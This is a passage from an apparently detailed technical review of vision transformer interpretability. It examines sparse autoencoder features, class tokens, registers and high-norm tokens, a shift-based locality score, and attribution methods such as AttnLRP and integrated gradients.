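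The dictionary may also describe the class token badly. Only one in 261 training vectors comes from the class token, so features devoted to it do little to reduce the overall training error. Fel and colleagues report that the dictionary explains 88% of the variation. If the class token varies about as much as a patch token, failing on it completely would lower that figure by less than half a percentage point, so the figure is no evidence that the class token is well described. The class token's small share of the training vectors cannot be the whole explanation, though, because registers supply only four times as many and have hundreds of features to themselves.

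A better explanation may be that the class token in this model consists mostly of patch content. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, blocked the class token's attention to the registers in the last layer of DINOv2. In the small and base sizes, the attention output computed from the patches alone matched the normal output almost perfectly. A mixture of patch vectors would plausibly need the same features as the patches, although the match may not be exact because attention multiplies each vector by learned matrices before mixing it in. A dictionary trained on class tokens alone, like the one Gu and colleagues built, could show how many features the class token uses when the dictionary does not also have to represent patches.

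### How many features are active on each token

Joseph and colleagues counted active features in a version of CLIP with patches 32 pixels wide, using dictionaries of 49,152 features. Each patch token had 300 to 700 active features, compared with 20 to 50 per token in the language model GPT-2. The patch counts were highest near the centre of the image in every layer up to the last. The class token had few active features until about layers 6 to 7 of 12, where the count rose sharply.

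It is tempting to read these counts as amounts of information, but they also depend on the length of the vector. Joseph and colleagues' standard dictionaries use the L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to a vector's length, while the reconstruction error grows with its square. Suppose a token's vector becomes $c$ times longer without changing direction. Writing its feature strengths as $c\,g$, the quantity to minimise becomes

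$$c^2\,\lVert x - W_{\text{dec}}\,g\rVert_2^2 + c\,\lambda\,\lVert g\rVert_1 ,$$

leaving out the offset. Dividing by $c^2$ shows that this is the original problem with a penalty of $\lambda/c$. For a vector ten times longer, the penalty is in effect ten times weaker, so more features can be active. Joseph and colleagues noticed the connection themselves. In the first layer, they attribute the spread in the counts to patch tokens with long vectors and a class token with a short one.

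Still, other studies also indicate that the class token gains most of its information about the image in the late layers. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reports an experiment that kept the class token out of layers 1 to 11 and inserted a fixed vector, the same for every image, at layer 12. It concludes from the result that the class token gathers global information mostly in the last layer. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) fitted linear probes at every layer of a large CLIP model. In the middle layers, the class token predicted the image's class less well than the average ordinary patch did, and it overtook the patches only in the final layers. If the two CLIP models behave alike, the number of active features therefore need not rise together with the amount of class information a linear probe can read.

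### What high-norm tokens hold

High-norm tokens complicate the division between local patches and a global class token because they sit on the patch grid but behave differently from their neighbours. Darcet and colleagues, who first described these tokens, found that those in DINOv2 became distinct around layer 15 of the 40-layer "giant" model, appeared only after a third of training, and occurred only in the three largest of six model sizes.

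Darcet and colleagues used linear probes to test what information these tokens contained. A probe identified the position of ordinary patch tokens 41.7% of the time, but that of high-norm tokens only 22.8% of the time. High-norm tokens were also worse for reconstructing the pixels of their own patch, but better for classifying the whole image. On a dataset of car models, a probe trained on one random high-norm token per image reached 85.2% accuracy, compared with 10.8% for one random ordinary patch token and 91.5% for the class token. The gap between high-norm and ordinary tokens was much smaller on ImageNet, at 69.0% against 65.8%. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network discards the local content of these patches and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

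Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the classification test on several models. They took the 2% of patch tokens with the longest vectors in each model and compared them with the rest. Their results, as ImageNet accuracy in percent, were:

| Model | Class token | Ordinary patch | Longest 2% of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | 81.6 | 50.0 | 68.3 |
| OpenCLIP, base | 75.8 | 59.2 | 69.5 |
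| DeiT III, medium | 81.1 | 69.2 | 79.0 |
| DINOv2, small | 74.8 | 55.6 | 57.0 |

In OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP), DeiT III (trained on labelled images) and the giant DINOv2, classification from the highest-norm tokens was about 10 to 18 points more accurate than from ordinary patches. The small DINOv2 has no distinct group of high-norm tokens, so its top 2% are simply the upper end of an ordinary range, and they did hardly better than the rest. In PVT, a model with a different architecture that merges neighbouring patches as it goes deeper, the highest-norm tokens were worse for classification than the others.

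A linear probe shows what information can be read from a token, but the network may not use all of it. Jiang and colleagues came closer to showing what the network uses by controlling the few neurons that produce high-norm tokens in a base-size OpenCLIP model. They copied each neuron's highest activation to chosen patches and set its activation to zero elsewhere. This let them place high-norm tokens at any patches they chose, including in a heart-shaped pattern.

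Switching off the neurons made the model lose about 20% of its accuracy at classifying ImageNet images from text descriptions. Moving their activity into an added register did not reduce accuracy. The model evidently needs the high-norm vectors, but they do not have to be in the image patches. In the large DINOv2, a probe on such an added register reached 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as on the original high-norm tokens and slightly more than on the registers of a model trained to use them (83.1%).

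### When the class token stops relying on patches

Registers clean up the patch grid, but they also let the network bypass it. Lappe and Giese found that the last layer's class token attends mainly to patches in the small and base DINOv2 models, and more to registers in the large and giant ones. When they repeated their blocking experiment on the larger models, the class token's output from patches alone no longer resembled its normal output. In the giant model, registers alone gave a closer match. A classifier trained on the normal output did poorly on the patch-only output.

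In one example from the giant model, the attention map over the patches looked clean and plausible, but the content that the class token collected from those patches had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 to everything it collected in the layer. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The patches that the class token attended to in the map therefore had almost no influence on the result.

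Leaving out registers does not solve the problem. In the giant DINOv2 without them, the class token's output depended mostly on its own state from the previous layer, which the residual stream carries forward. Lappe and Giese regard the class token as a register itself. They suggest that very large models do most of their processing of the whole image before the last layer and then need only small corrections from the patches.

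Their study also resolves a disagreement about what high-norm tokens contain. Wang, Zhang and Salzmann had argued in 2024 that these tokens are independent of the image, because their vectors are almost identical from one image to the next. Lappe and Giese found the same for registers in the giant model, where the longest register had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images. But a few enormous entries dominate that number. Suppose two vectors share one entry of 100, while the rest of each vector has a length of 3.3 and is completely unrelated to the rest of the other. Their cosine similarity is

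$$\frac{100^2}{100^2 + 3.3^2} \approx 0.9989 .$$

So the content can differ entirely between images even when the similarity is this high. The network can still use that content because layer normalization scales down the very large entries before the next attention step.

Normalization also helps separate the class token from the patches. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, compared the two kinds of token before and after each step of the network. Attention made them more alike, and the normalization just before the next attention step reduced their similarity to near zero or below. Normalization can separate them while using the same weights for every token because the class token and the patches have their largest values in different entries of their vectors.

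Because the network already distinguished between kinds of token, Marouani and colleagues gave each kind its own normalization weights. This increased the parameter count by 0.05% and improved segmentation, the task of labelling every region of an image, by 1.1 points on average. Classification accuracy fell from 85.4% to 85.1%. When they also separated some of the early-layer weights that produce queries, keys and values, the segmentation gain rose to 2.2 points, with about 8% more parameters. These results are another reason to doubt that a single dictionary, trained mostly on patches, describes the class token well.

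### Are high-norm tokens texture sinks?

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, propose a different role for high-norm patch tokens, which are the patch tokens with the longest vectors. They trained separate sparse autoencoders on these tokens and on the registers in layer 8 of the small DINOv2. They then had a vision-language model, Gemma 3, describe the nine patches that activated each feature most strongly. Register features mostly received descriptions of objects and other high-level concepts, while features of the high-norm patch tokens received descriptions of background and texture. Varma and colleagues therefore call the high-norm patch tokens texture sinks, places where the network puts structural and textural information so that it does not interfere with the rest.

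The choice of model is a serious problem for this claim. In the small DINOv2, the longest patch tokens hold barely more information about the whole image than the others do (see the table above). Varma and colleagues selected the longest 2.37% of patch tokens, the share that Darcet and colleagues had found above their length cutoff in the giant model. That cutoff separated two distinct groups, but taking a fixed percentage always returns some tokens, even if there is no second group. On a grid of 256 patches it returns about six per image, and in the small model these may be ordinary patches with slightly long vectors.

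The labelling method would also favour texture even if high-norm tokens stored information about the whole image, because these tokens tend to sit on plain background. If the network used a patch of sky to store the fact that the picture contains a car, Gemma 3 would be given only the sky and would describe it as a smooth blue texture. Varma and colleagues checked their labels by projecting DINOv2's activations into CLIP's space and found a similar grouping. That check addresses a possible bias in Gemma 3, but not the choice of tokens. A stronger test would change the main object in an image, keep the background the same, and measure whether the features of the giant DINOv2's high-norm tokens change.

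### Removing features from registers

Varma and colleagues also tested how much the features matter to the network. For each image, they ran the chosen tokens through the autoencoder, set the five most active features to zero, rebuilt the vectors and put them back. They measured how far this lowered the cosine similarity between the network's later representation and the original. They then did the same with the five least active features. The drops were:

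| Dictionary trained on | Five most active removed | Five least active removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | 48.17% | 47.05% | 1.12 |
| Longest patch tokens | 0.31% | 0.28% | 0.03 |
| All tokens, model without registers | 0.65% | 0.30% | 0.35 |
| All tokens, model with registers | 7.86% | 7.39% | 0.47 |

Varma and colleagues calculate from the first column that register features are about 150 times more important to the stability of the representation than those of the long patch tokens. But the second column is nearly the same as the first. The least active features contribute little to a register's vector, so removing them should have done little damage, yet it did almost as much as removing the most active ones. The 48.17% drop therefore does not show that the content of the most active features matters. The 1.12-point difference between the columns is a better estimate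 of what those features add, and it is not far above the differences for the two dictionaries trained on all tokens.

Much of the remaining damage may come from the autoencoder. The procedure puts back a rebuilt vector, and the dictionaries trained on only one kind of special token rebuilt their vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.63 to the originals (an angle of 51 degrees). A register this far from its normal value could disrupt the network even if no features were removed. To measure this, the experiment would need another condition in which the autoencoder rebuilds the registers with all their features in place. If that alone lowered similarity by 47%, removing the features would explain almost none of the result.

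Varma and colleagues conclude that the large drop does not depend mainly on the meaning of the removed features. They attribute it to the registers acting together as a buffer. Overwriting one register with an average vector lowered similarity by only about 0.01, but overwriting two lowered it by about 0.50. Once two were overwritten, the same five features became the most active whatever the image showed. They infer that the network can lose one register safely but that losing a second causes a general failure.

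Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, tested more directly whether the network needs what is in its registers. They overwrote all four registers after every layer in several ways. One was to set them to zero, a common way to test what a part of a network does. This reduced classification accuracy from 67.3% to 48.4% in the small DINOv2 with registers, and from 62.0% to 25.4% in DINOv3, the newer model in the same family. They conclude that zeroing overstates how much the networks depend on register content, so these drops alone do not show that registers are indispensable.

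A vector of zeros, however, is very different from the registers that the later layers received in training. Parodi and colleagues therefore tried three more realistic replacements: the average register vector for each layer, random noise with the same mean and variance, and registers taken from other images. All three kept classification, segmentation and the matching of corresponding patches within about one point of normal. When every image in the small DINOv2 had another image's registers, accuracy was 67.8%, slightly higher than with the original registers. The replacements lowered the patch tokens' similarity to their original values to about 0.95, whereas zeroing lowered it to 0.605.

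For these tasks, the network needs something that looks like a register in each slot, but the content from the particular image hardly matters. This is consistent with the linear probes, because a register can hold information that a researcher or a monitor could read but that the network doesn't need to classify the image. Baxevanakis and colleagues found a hint that information in the registers overlaps with information in the other tokens. Their classifiers on the small DINOv2 scored 82.28% with the class token and the average patch as input, and 82.12% with the registers as well. Parodi and colleagues did not test few-shot learning or image generation, where a register's exact content might matter more.

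They also replaced the class token with its average, and accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. They take this as evidence that the class token's content is specific to each image. It surely is, given how well probes work on it, but this experiment could hardly have ended differently, because the classifier uses the final class token and the replacement made that vector the same for every image.

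Registers seem to make the patches less dependent on the class token. Zeroing the class token cut the segmentation score from 70.8 to 33.7 in the small DINOv2 without registers, but only from 71.3 to 70.7 in the one with them. However, zeroing exaggerated the importance of registers, so it may also exaggerate the patches' dependence on the class token.

The two studies of registers conflict on one point. Both used the small DINOv2 with registers, but Varma and colleagues saw a large failure after overwriting two registers with an average, while Parodi and colleagues overwrote all four with an average and saw almost no failure. The type of average may explain the difference. *How Register Tokens Reshape Information Flow in Vision Transformers* (Parodi and Segado, 2026) reports that one of this model's four registers has a cosine similarity of only 0.11 to the others, which have similarities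 of 0.47 to 0.62 among themselves. A single average over all four would be a poor substitute for that register, and possibly as disruptive as a vector of zeros. An average of each register's own values would not have this problem.

Registers also differ in how much information about the image they hold. In the small DINOv3, Parodi and Segado found that the register with the most attention (21.1%) gave a classification accuracy of only 3.0%, while another gave 50.1%. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports a similar split in networks that generate images. Halfway through such a network, probes reached an accuracy of about 0.9 on some registers, about 0.4 on others and about 0.02 on those with the longest vectors. The paper treats the registers with the longest vectors as norm sinks, which absorb large values that would otherwise appear in the patches, and finds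 that registers with vectors of moderate length hold the information about the image.

If the same division exists in DINOv2, some of the disagreement over special tokens could come from averaging over registers with different functions. One way to check is to measure the footprint entropy of the register-only features of Fel and colleagues, which is 0 bits for a feature that fires on only one register and 2 bits for one that fires equally on all four.

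## Does a feature stay in place when the image is shifted?

Footprint entropy sums a feature's activity over a whole dataset, so it doesn't show whether the feature stays on its object within one picture. If the camera had pointed slightly further left, a feature for dogs' ears should still fire on the ears. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim test this by shifting an image by one patch and measuring how far each feature's activation map moves relative to the picture. They call a feature local if it stays on the same content, and global if it moves unpredictably. However, a feature can move unpredictably without representing anything about the picture as a whole.

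### Two crops, one patch apart

CLIP-L/14, the large CLIP model with patches 14 pixels wide, divides an image into a 16 by 16 grid. The researchers resize a picture to 238 by 238 pixels, which is 17 patches each way, and take two 224-pixel square crops from it. The first crop is from the top left corner. The second is from the bottom right corner, one patch further right and one patch further down. The crops share a 15 by 15 grid of 225 patches, and each has 31 patches along two of its edges that the other lacks.

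Every shared patch contains the same pixels in both crops, because the shift is a whole patch. A shift of five pixels would cut the picture into different squares. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) lists this cutting step among the parts of the network whose output does not simply shift along with the image. The position vector is another such part, and it does change between the crops. A dog's nose in row 8 and column 8 of the first crop is in row 7 and column 7 of the second, so the network adds a different position vector to it. The nose's surroundings also change, because each crop contains 31 patches that the other lacks, and every patch can attend to them. When a feature moves, the cause may be the new position, the new surroundings or both, and the procedure does not separate them.

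### From two maps to a score

For each dictionary feature, Ro and colleagues pick the five ImageNet validation images on which it is most active and make two crops of each. They record the feature's activation map on the shared grid in both crops, then scale each map so that its values add up to one. The scaled maps show where the feature is active but not how strongly.

The researchers compare the two maps with the earth mover's distance, which treats each map as a pile of earth. The distance is the least work that would reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it travels. For maps $P$ and $Q$,

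$$\mathrm{EMD}(P,Q)=\min_{T\ge 0}\ \sum_{a,b} T_{ab}\,d_{ab}, \qquad \sum_b T_{ab}=P_a,\quad \sum_a T_{ab}=Q_b ,$$

where $T_{ab}$ is the amount moved from patch $a$ to patch $b$, and $d_{ab}$ is the straight-line distance between them, in patches. The Contextual Dependency Score of feature $j$ is the average of this distance over the five images, divided by the diagonal $D$ of the shared grid:

$$\mathrm{CDS}_j=\frac{1}{5D}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\mathrm{EMD}\big(P_j^{(m)},\,Q_j^{(m)}\big), \qquad D=15\sqrt{2}\approx 21.2 .$$

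Suppose the ear feature fires on six patches. If it fires on the same six patches of the dog in both crops, its map doesn't move and the score is 0. If the whole map moves 3 patches to the side in every image, the score is 3/21.2, or about 0.14. If it moves 8 patches, the score is about 0.38. Ro and colleagues set the threshold for CLIP-L/14 at 0.20, which corresponds to an average movement of 4.2 patches. The feature would therefore count as local with the 3-patch shift and global with the 8-patch shift.

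The score combines how far the activity moves with how much of it moves. A feature that keeps half of its activity in place while the other half jumps 8 patches scores 0.19, just under the threshold. The score is also averaged over images, so the longest possible jump, from one corner of the shared grid to the opposite one, adds only 0.19 if it happens in one image out of five. In CLIP-L/14, a feature that stays still in four of its five images therefore always counts as local. A feature that fired on a single random patch in each crop would score about 0.37 on average.

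Ro and colleagues show one low-scoring and one high-scoring feature, from opposite ends of the scale, for CLIP-L/14-336px, a version of the same model that takes larger images and has a 24 by 24 grid. The first fires on a specific kind of content and scores 0.017, which means it moves about half a patch on average. The second scores 0.32, or about ten patches. Its maps are diffuse, and the images that activate it have no obvious theme, though other high-scoring features in the supplement do activate on broadly related images.

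### How far high-norm tokens move

The idea for the score came from high-norm tokens, the unusually long patch tokens that tend to appear on plain background. Ro and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class, and made two crops of each. In both crops they recorded how much attention the class token gives to each patch. They then split this attention map into a part for the high-norm tokens and a part for all other patches, and computed the earth mover's distance between the crops for each part. These are the average distances, in patches:

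| Model | Ordinary patches | High-norm tokens |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.50 | 5.39 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 1.33 | 4.41 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | 1.49 | 5.18 |
| DINOv2, base | 0.61 | 6.96 |
| DeiT III, base | 0.38 | 5.97 |
| SigLIP 2, base | 3.75 | 7.18 |

Attention to the high-norm tokens moved further in all six models. A small shift causes most of this movement. When Ro and colleagues increased the shift in CLIP-L/14-336px from one patch to four, the distance for high-norm tokens rose only from 5.2 to 6.9. At six patches it fell to 5.5, partly because the crops overlapped less.

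The comparison makes ordinary patches look steadier than they may be. According to *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, a CLIP-L/14 image naturally has only two or three high-norm tokens, so if one of them moves, a large part of the map moves with it. There are more than 200 ordinary patches, so when attention drops at one and rises at its neighbour, only a small part of the map moves, and only by one patch. A fairer comparison would use the two or three most attended ordinary patches in each crop. Ro and colleagues come closer to this with a single attention head known to focus on objects. In that head of CLIP-L/14, attention to ordinary patches moved 0.80 patches and attention to high-norm tokens moved 4.40, so the difference probably doesn't come only from the number of tokens.

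The DINOv2 row is harder to interpret. Baxevanakis and colleagues saw no high-norm tokens in the final output of the base-size DINOv2, whereas Ro and colleagues studied its second-to-last layer and counted every token with a norm above 100. These tokens may have high norms in that layer and return to ordinary norms in the last one. The two studies would then agree, but anyone who looked only at the model's output would miss the tokens.

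### Which features score high

Ro and colleagues trained one dictionary for each CLIP model on patch tokens from the last layer, without the class token. They used a variant of the top-k rule, called BatchTopK, which keeps an average of 30 features per token across a batch. Most scores formed one large peak near the low end, with smaller peaks further up. The researchers chose a threshold for each model by eye, between the large peak and the others:

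| Model | Threshold | High-scoring features | Share of dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 0.14 | 7,247 of 24,576 | 29% |
| CLIP-L/14 | 0.20 | 4,881 of 32,768 | 15% |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | 0.13 | 10,445 of 32,768 | 32% |

The shares of high-scoring features are not comparable between models, because the thresholds differ relative to the width of the patch grid. A feature has to move an average of 4.2 patches to count as high-scoring in both CLIP-L/14 and its 336-pixel version, but the grid is 15 patches wide in the first and 23 in the second.

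The two groups of features are active on different tokens. On ordinary patch tokens in CLIP-L/14, the low-scoring group had an average activation of 52.4 and the high-scoring group 2.7. On high-norm tokens, the averages were 25.4 and 171.6 respectively. CLIP-B/16 showed the same pattern. In CLIP-L/14-336px, however, the low-scoring group was more active on high-norm tokens (89.3) than on ordinary ones (50.9). Ro and colleagues noticed that many background patches in this model have fairly high norms, and they suggest that its high-norm tokens share features with the background around them.

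For the other models, Ro and colleagues gave each token $t$ a score of its own, by averaging the scores of its features weighted by their activations $a_{t,j}$:

$$\mathrm{awCDS}(t)=\frac{\sum_j a_{t,j}\,\mathrm{CDS}_j}{\sum_j a_{t,j}} .$$

They sorted the tokens of DINOv2, DeiT III and SigLIP 2 by length, and the average score rose steeply only among the very longest.

The high-scoring features are therefore mostly those of high-norm tokens, so their scores are not independent. A high-norm token in CLIP-L/14 has about 14 active features. If the token jumps eight patches, any of those features that fire nowhere else jump eight patches too, whatever they represent. Thousands of high scores could thus arise solely because the network changes which patch has the high-norm token.

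### Removing each group

Ro and colleagues next tested what each group contributes. They rebuilt each patch token from one group of features, subtracted the result from the original token, and trained linear probes on what was left. The probes classified ImageNet photographs from the average patch token, segmented scenes from ADE20K, and estimated depth in indoor images from NYUd. The ADE20K score measures how well the predicted regions overlap with the true ones. The NYUd score measures error, so lower is better.

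| Model | Features removed | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ADE20K overlap (%) | NYUd error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | none | 74.82 | 25.87 | 0.884 |
| | high-scoring | 75.54 | 26.02 | 0.862 |
| | low-scoring | 64.86 | 11.65 | 0.948 |
| CLIP-L/14 | none | 80.82 | 26.66 | 0.803 |
| | high-scoring | 81.28 | 26.44 | 0.799 |
| | low-scoring | 78.30 | 13.89 | 0.888 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | none | 80.69 | 24.89 | 0.806 |
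| | high-scoring | 82.11 | 24.00 | 0.789 |
| | low-scoring | 82.89 | 15.48 | 0.883 |

Removing the low-scoring features cut the segmentation score by a third to a half or more in every model, but classification in CLIP-L/14 fell by only 2.5 points. Segmentation needs details about each patch, while a summary of the image can be enough for classification, so this difference is the best support in these experiments for calling the low-scoring features local.

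Removing the low-scoring features was likely to damage segmentation, though, whatever they represent. In CLIP-L/14 they make up 85% of the dictionary and account for nearly all feature activity on ordinary patches, so subtracting them removes most of what the dictionary can describe in nearly the whole image. A useful control would remove random features with the same total activation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show why such controls matter in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They restricted the directions or activation patterns of dictionaries to random values, and these dictionaries scored 0.73 on a test of causal editing, against 0.72 for fully trained ones.

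The subtraction also leaves the dictionary's reconstruction error in the token. For CLIP-L/14, this error is 17.6% of the variance, so some of the 78.30% accuracy without low-scoring features may come from information the dictionary missed rather than from the high-scoring features.

Removing the high-scoring features improved ImageNet accuracy in all three models. If these features held information about the whole image that the classifier needed, accuracy should have fallen. But they may hold information that is also available elsewhere. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) tested a network trained on ImageNet labels by hiding the patches whose features correlated most strongly with the class token, which were mostly background. Hiding up to 70% of the patches in this order did not reduce accuracy, and in some cases raised it by about a point. The paper suggests that information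 about the foreground had spread into the background during training, so a classifier could still get it from the foreground.

High-norm tokens may also distort the average that the probe receives. In an image of 256 patches, three tokens with ten times the usual length would make up about a tenth of the total vector length. Removing their main features would shrink them and could make the average easier to classify, even if those features carried no harmful information. CLIP-L/14-336px fits this kind of explanation, because its accuracy improved when the researchers removed either group, and the two groups cannot both be useless for classification. Ro and colleagues propose that removing features can make a representation easier for a linear classifier to use, even when those features contain useful information.

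Ro and colleagues obtained similar results on DINOv2, DeiT III and SigLIP 2. Removing high-scoring features improved classification at all three sizes of each model. Removing low-scoring features reduced it, but less in larger models. In the base sizes, removing low-scoring features lowered segmentation scores from 25.3 to 15.5 in DINOv2, from 26.5 to 8.4 in DeiT III and from 35.6 to 16.9 in SigLIP 2. Removing high-scoring features changed the segmentation score by less than one point in each.

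Such small changes are weak evidence, because each CLIP result is the best of five training runs on the validation set, with no measure of how much the runs varied. The probes were also fairly weak. Jiang and colleagues reached 48.2 on ADE20K with a linear probe on the large DINOv2, nearly double what Ro and colleagues scored with the base model, and model size alone may not explain the gap. In the depth test, Ro and colleagues also attached the unaltered class token to every patch, so the probe still had a summary of the whole image even after they removed the high-scoring features.

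### Does a feature that moves represent the whole image?

A high score shows that the pixels inside a patch do not by themselves determine whether the feature fires there. An identical patch can have the feature in one crop and lack it in the other. A monitor that used a high-scoring feature's activation map to locate an altered region could therefore point to the wrong part of the picture. The score does not identify the pixels that drive the feature, and finding them requires an attribution method.

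The test also does not measure how widespread a feature is. A feature that is equally active on every patch has the same map in both crops and scores 0, even though it covers the whole image. A feature for motion blur might behave this way. The "Elsewhere" features that Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2, which fire on everything except the main object, should also score low, and so count as local, if they fire on the same background in both crops.

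A feature that always fires on the same patch, such as the one in row 5 and column 5, would also count as local, whatever the picture shows. The content moves one patch diagonally between the two crops, a distance of $\sqrt{2}$ patches. The score is therefore $\sqrt{2}/(15\sqrt{2}) = 1/15$, or about 0.07, well below the threshold. A low score means that the feature stayed close to its earlier place, but not that it followed the content.

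A feature for grass texture could produce the opposite error. If the top-k rule keeps only its strongest activations in a photograph of a large lawn, a slight change in their order could move the map from one end of the lawn to the other. The feature would then score high even though it represents only local texture.

High-norm tokens may jump for a similar reason. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* masked the most prominent high-norm token in CLIP-L/14, and another patch took its place. When that patch was masked too, a third took over, and the replacements followed a roughly fixed order. If several background patches are almost equally suitable, a new position vector or a new strip of pixels at the edge could change which one comes first. This would explain the jumps without any assumption about what the token holds.

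*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, compares the large activations in these tokens to a bias term, a constant that the network adds regardless of its input. Such a constant could move between background patches as easily as a summary of the scene could.

The probes that classified whole images from single high-norm tokens are better evidence for global content, so Ro and colleagues may well be right that many high-scoring features carry information about the whole image. But the probes measure tokens, which can contain both a constant part and a part that depends on the image. A feature that fires on such a token may represent either part.

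The dictionary makes it harder to separate the two parts. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied language models in which a few huge values make most of the variation between tokens lie along one direction. Top-k and BatchTopK dictionaries both rebuilt this direction from a different set of features in each training run. On average, 47 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model had no match in a second run. One dictionary explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The dictionaries of Ro and colleagues rebuild CLIP-L/14's high-norm tokens with a cosine similarity of 0.999, but this similarity may also reflect only the few largest values.

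Some high-scoring features could therefore be arbitrary pieces of one large vector. Most probably are not, because Delisle and Tan found only 38 to 106 such pieces in each dictionary, about 1% of the active features, while Ro and colleagues count thousands of high-scoring features. The finding also comes from language models and may not extend to images.

Ordinary features can change between training runs as well. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five dictionaries in each of three settings on DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature from the network, separately removed its closest match in another dictionary, and compared the effects on the output. The effects agreed closely for 12% to 70% of the pairs, depending on the setting. Ro and colleagues trained one dictionary per model, so the score of any single feature is less certain than the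 overall pattern, which recurs in six models.

The shifted crops could test for global content more directly if researchers also recorded each feature's strength, which the score discards. Two crops of one photograph show nearly the same scene, so a feature that represents something about the whole scene should have about the same total strength in both, wherever it fires. Its strength should differ in photographs of other scenes, whereas a constant would have the same strength in every photograph.

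## Does a feature fire where its evidence lies?

The shift test cannot identify the pixels that make a feature fire. Researchers usually name a feature after what they see in the patch where it fires most strongly. But attention may have carried the evidence to that patch from elsewhere, as with CLIP's "Despair" feature, which fired on a patch of bare floor.

### The effective receptive field of one activation

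Because every token can attend to every other, a feature's theoretical receptive field is the whole image, which is no help in explaining it. The effective receptive field is narrower: it consists of the parts of one particular image that drive one particular activation. Han and colleagues define it as a score for every patch $p$ of an image $I$:

$$\mathrm{ERF}_k(I) = \{\,(p,\ A(p \mid z_k, I)) : p \in I\,\},$$

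where $z_k$ is the strength of feature $k$ on the chosen token and $A$ is the share of that strength that an attribution method credits to patch $p$. A spike-triggered average describes a cell over thousands of stimuli, whereas this map holds for a single activation in a single picture. It also depends on the attribution method, since two methods can give the same patch different scores.

The definition also applies to the class token, because it needs only a number to explain, not a position on the grid. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, the extended 2026 study, describes a class-token feature in CLIP labeled "green image". The feature has no activation map, but its effective receptive field covers the green regions throughout the scene.

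### Tracing relevance back to the pixels

Han and colleagues mainly use attention-aware layer-wise relevance propagation, or AttnLRP, which Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) developed for transformers. The method treats the feature's strength as credit, called relevance, and passes it back layer by layer to the image. Ideally, the total relevance stays the same at every layer.

The first step goes through the autoencoder. An active feature's strength is a weighted sum of the numbers in the token's vector, plus an offset, so each number receives the amount it contributed. The same rule applies to the linear layers of the transformer:

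$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{W_{ji}\, x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon}\, R_j .$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $W_{ji}$ is its weight in output $z_j$, and $R_j$ is the relevance of that output. The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero.

At this point all the relevance is on one token. Suppose it is the floor patch on which the "Despair" feature fires with a strength of 10. Leaving out the MLP, the token's vector is its earlier vector plus the attention output. If the earlier vector accounts for 3 units and attention for 7, then 3 units stay on the floor patch. Attention multiplies weights by value vectors, and AttnLRP gives each factor half of the relevance, or 3.5 units. If patches showing spilled pills supplied four fifths of the attention output, their value vectors receive 2.8 units. The 3.5 units for the attention weights pass through the softmax to the queries and keys, so a patch can also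 receive relevance because the floor patch attended to it. Repeating this through all the earlier layers gives a score for each patch of the image.

The softmax step does not preserve the total. Its rule is

$$R_i = x_i \Big( R^{A}_i - s_i \sum_j R^{A}_j \Big),$$

where $x_i$ is a score before the softmax, $s_i$ the resulting attention weight and $R^{A}_i$ the relevance of that weight. Even if every score were zero, the softmax would still give all 257 tokens equal weight. Achtibat and colleagues treat this default as a hidden offset that absorbs some of the relevance. They also found that vision transformers produce much noisier maps than language models do, so they use a modified linear rule for them.

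Relevance maps can also miss the effect of position. According to *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025), earlier versions of relevance propagation for transformers ignored positional encoding, the information about where each token sits, and so failed to preserve total relevance. DINOv2, for example, has a feature that marks the left side of the image. Position vectors may drive that feature more than any pixel does, and a relevance map over the image cannot show this.

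The maps can also fail to distinguish evidence for a feature from evidence against it. To get one score per patch, *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* takes the Euclidean norm of the patch's relevance values, and this norm is never negative. A patch with the values (1, −1) scores 1.41 and one with (0.4, 0.4) scores 0.57, although the first patch's values add up to 0 and the second's to 0.8. A bright patch may therefore have had no net effect on the feature, or even have suppressed it.

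### Gradients, paths and coalitions

Han and colleagues compared AttnLRP with three other attribution methods. The simplest is the plain gradient, which takes one backward pass but describes only the effect of very small changes to the image.

Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image $x'$, such as a black one, to the real image $x$:

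$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_k\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

The scores add up to the difference between the feature's strength on the real image and on the baseline. In practice, a researcher approximates the integral with a series of images that brighten from black to the real image, and each image needs its own backward pass.

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory. The Shapley value of a patch is the change in the feature when that patch appears, averaged over all the orders in which the patches could appear. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) explains that an exact calculation has to evaluate every combination of patches, and 256 patches have about $10^{77}$. KernelSHAP therefore samples some of the combinations and fits a weighted linear regression, as *A Unified Approach to Interpreting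 Model Predictions* (2017) describes.

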